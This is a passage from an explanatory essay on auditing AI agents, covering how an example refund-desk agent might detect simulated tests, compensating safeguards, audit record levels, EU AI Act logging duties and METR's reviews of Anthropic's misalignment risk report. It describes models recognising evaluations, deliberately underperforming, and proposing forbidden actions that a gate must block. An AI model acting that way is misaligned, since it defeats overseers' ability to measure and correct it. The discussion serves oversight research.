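A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that a model could deliberately underperform on a test, because someone told it to or by its own choice. More realistic tests help, but Anthropic acknowledges that it measures imperfectly whether models recognize them.

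If every simulated customer opened an account yesterday, a model at the refund desk might detect the simulation and follow the policy more strictly than usual. To check for this, the auditor can compare simulated cases with similar ones in the shop's real log. If the agent pays 4% of late requests in the simulation and 20% in the log, the simulation is a poor guide to its normal behaviour, whatever the reason for the difference.

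People recognize tests too. An administrator who spots a planted refund may read the next few tickets more carefully than usual, and the audit will then overestimate the catch rate. Realistic test tickets, spread over several months, make this less likely.

Testing one part at a time can also miss parts that compensate for each other, such as two checks that would each stop the same refund. Switching parts off in pairs reveals this overlap, and six parts have only 15 pairs. But testing in pairs would still miss three checks that would each stop the same refund.

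Compensation can also hide a change over time. Suppose a new model proposes a forbidden card ten times as often as the old one, and the gate blocks every attempt. The money still goes to the right place, so an auditor who counts only completed refunds would miss that the shop now depends much more on the gate. The auditor could detect this by counting blocked calls.

### The records an auditor needs

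None of these comparisons is possible unless someone has kept the right records. Mahale sets out 12 requirements for them, grouped into levels:

| Level | What the records allow | What they must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | General monitoring of the system | Technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstructing the run behind a decision | The order and type of each step, its inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't use a model |
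| L2 | Rerunning one step with the rest unchanged | How the system generated its random numbers, the model's probabilities, the exact model, software and hardware, which tools are safe to rerun, and the outside data that tools read |
| L3 | Defending the result against a challenge | Everything above, kept as long as the documentation, with someone responsible for each part of the run, and effects reported with their direction and any undefined cases |

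According to Mahale, most monitoring software already reaches L1, but finding the cause of a decision requires L2. Recording how the system generates random numbers adds no overhead if the developer plans for it, but it can't be added afterwards. Storing the model's probabilities is the most demanding requirement. Reruns are possible without them but give less precise results.

A single company can't always meet the L3 requirements. The shop may have the conversation log, the model provider may have the details of the model's software, and a payment company may have the record of the transfer. Unless they all use the same identifier for the run, nobody can reconstruct it.

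Mahale derived the list from what the replay calculations need, and no provider has yet tried to follow it. Its types of step include model calls, tool calls and memory reads, but not human approvals. An auditor of the refund desk would also need to know what the administrator saw and decided, and how long the ticket was open.

The shop should save a copy of the agent's notes, prompts and settings at each audit so that auditors can compare them over time. Without January's notes, the auditor in the example could have shown that the agent had changed, but not that the notes were the main reason.

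### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't require such records for a refund desk, because its logging and oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that assesses whether people are creditworthy is in that class. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, delayed many of the duties for such systems by 16 months, but not all of them:

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
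|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | People can effectively oversee the system, which includes being able to understand its limits, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | The provider investigates serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | People can get an explanation of certain decisions that affect them | 2 August 2026 |

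The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Mahale points out that this leaves a gap, because someone refused a loan already has a right to an explanation, but until December 2027 the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs that could support one.

The explanation that Article 86 requires is also limited. The lender must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system produced its output. An honest account of the system's role could still be revealing. If a loan officer approves every recommendation unread, it would be misleading to say that the officer makes the decision and the system only advises. Planted cases could show whether the officer is approving recommendations this way, but Article 86 doesn't require them.

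Article 12 sets no minimum content for a credit-scoring system's logs. It sets one only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The European Commission has asked standards bodies to specify what logs should contain, but its request only refers them back to Article 12. A draft standard on logging may require more, but it isn't public yet.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. A provider could install a clear display and a working stop button and still not know whether the people using them stop any bad decisions. An audit with planted cases would show whether they do.

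Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, unless other laws require longer. A bank that audits its agent twice a year and keeps logs for the minimum period could delete January's logs just before its July audit.

After a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. An auditor should therefore run any experiments at that stage on a copy of the system.

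### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside auditors of AI developers often have less information than the auditor in the refund example. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. The argument relies partly on claims about the models, including that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and partly on safeguards that would limit the damage.

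In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

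That is a much weaker result than showing that the safeguards work. If the models' limits are keeping the risk low, a more capable model could raise it without any other change, and Anthropic might not notice.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess Anthropic's argument and evidence, but they didn't switch off a safeguard or plant a test case to see what happened. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

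Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. METR (2026) had also used results from its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report on the model's sabotage risk.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

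Readers can check less of this work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. In October, by contrast, readers could see everything METR wanted to publish, but METR had seen only Anthropic's account.

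Anthropic says it now gives six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Mother Jones notes that such access still depends on company policy and that the arrangement is far less independent than bank examination.
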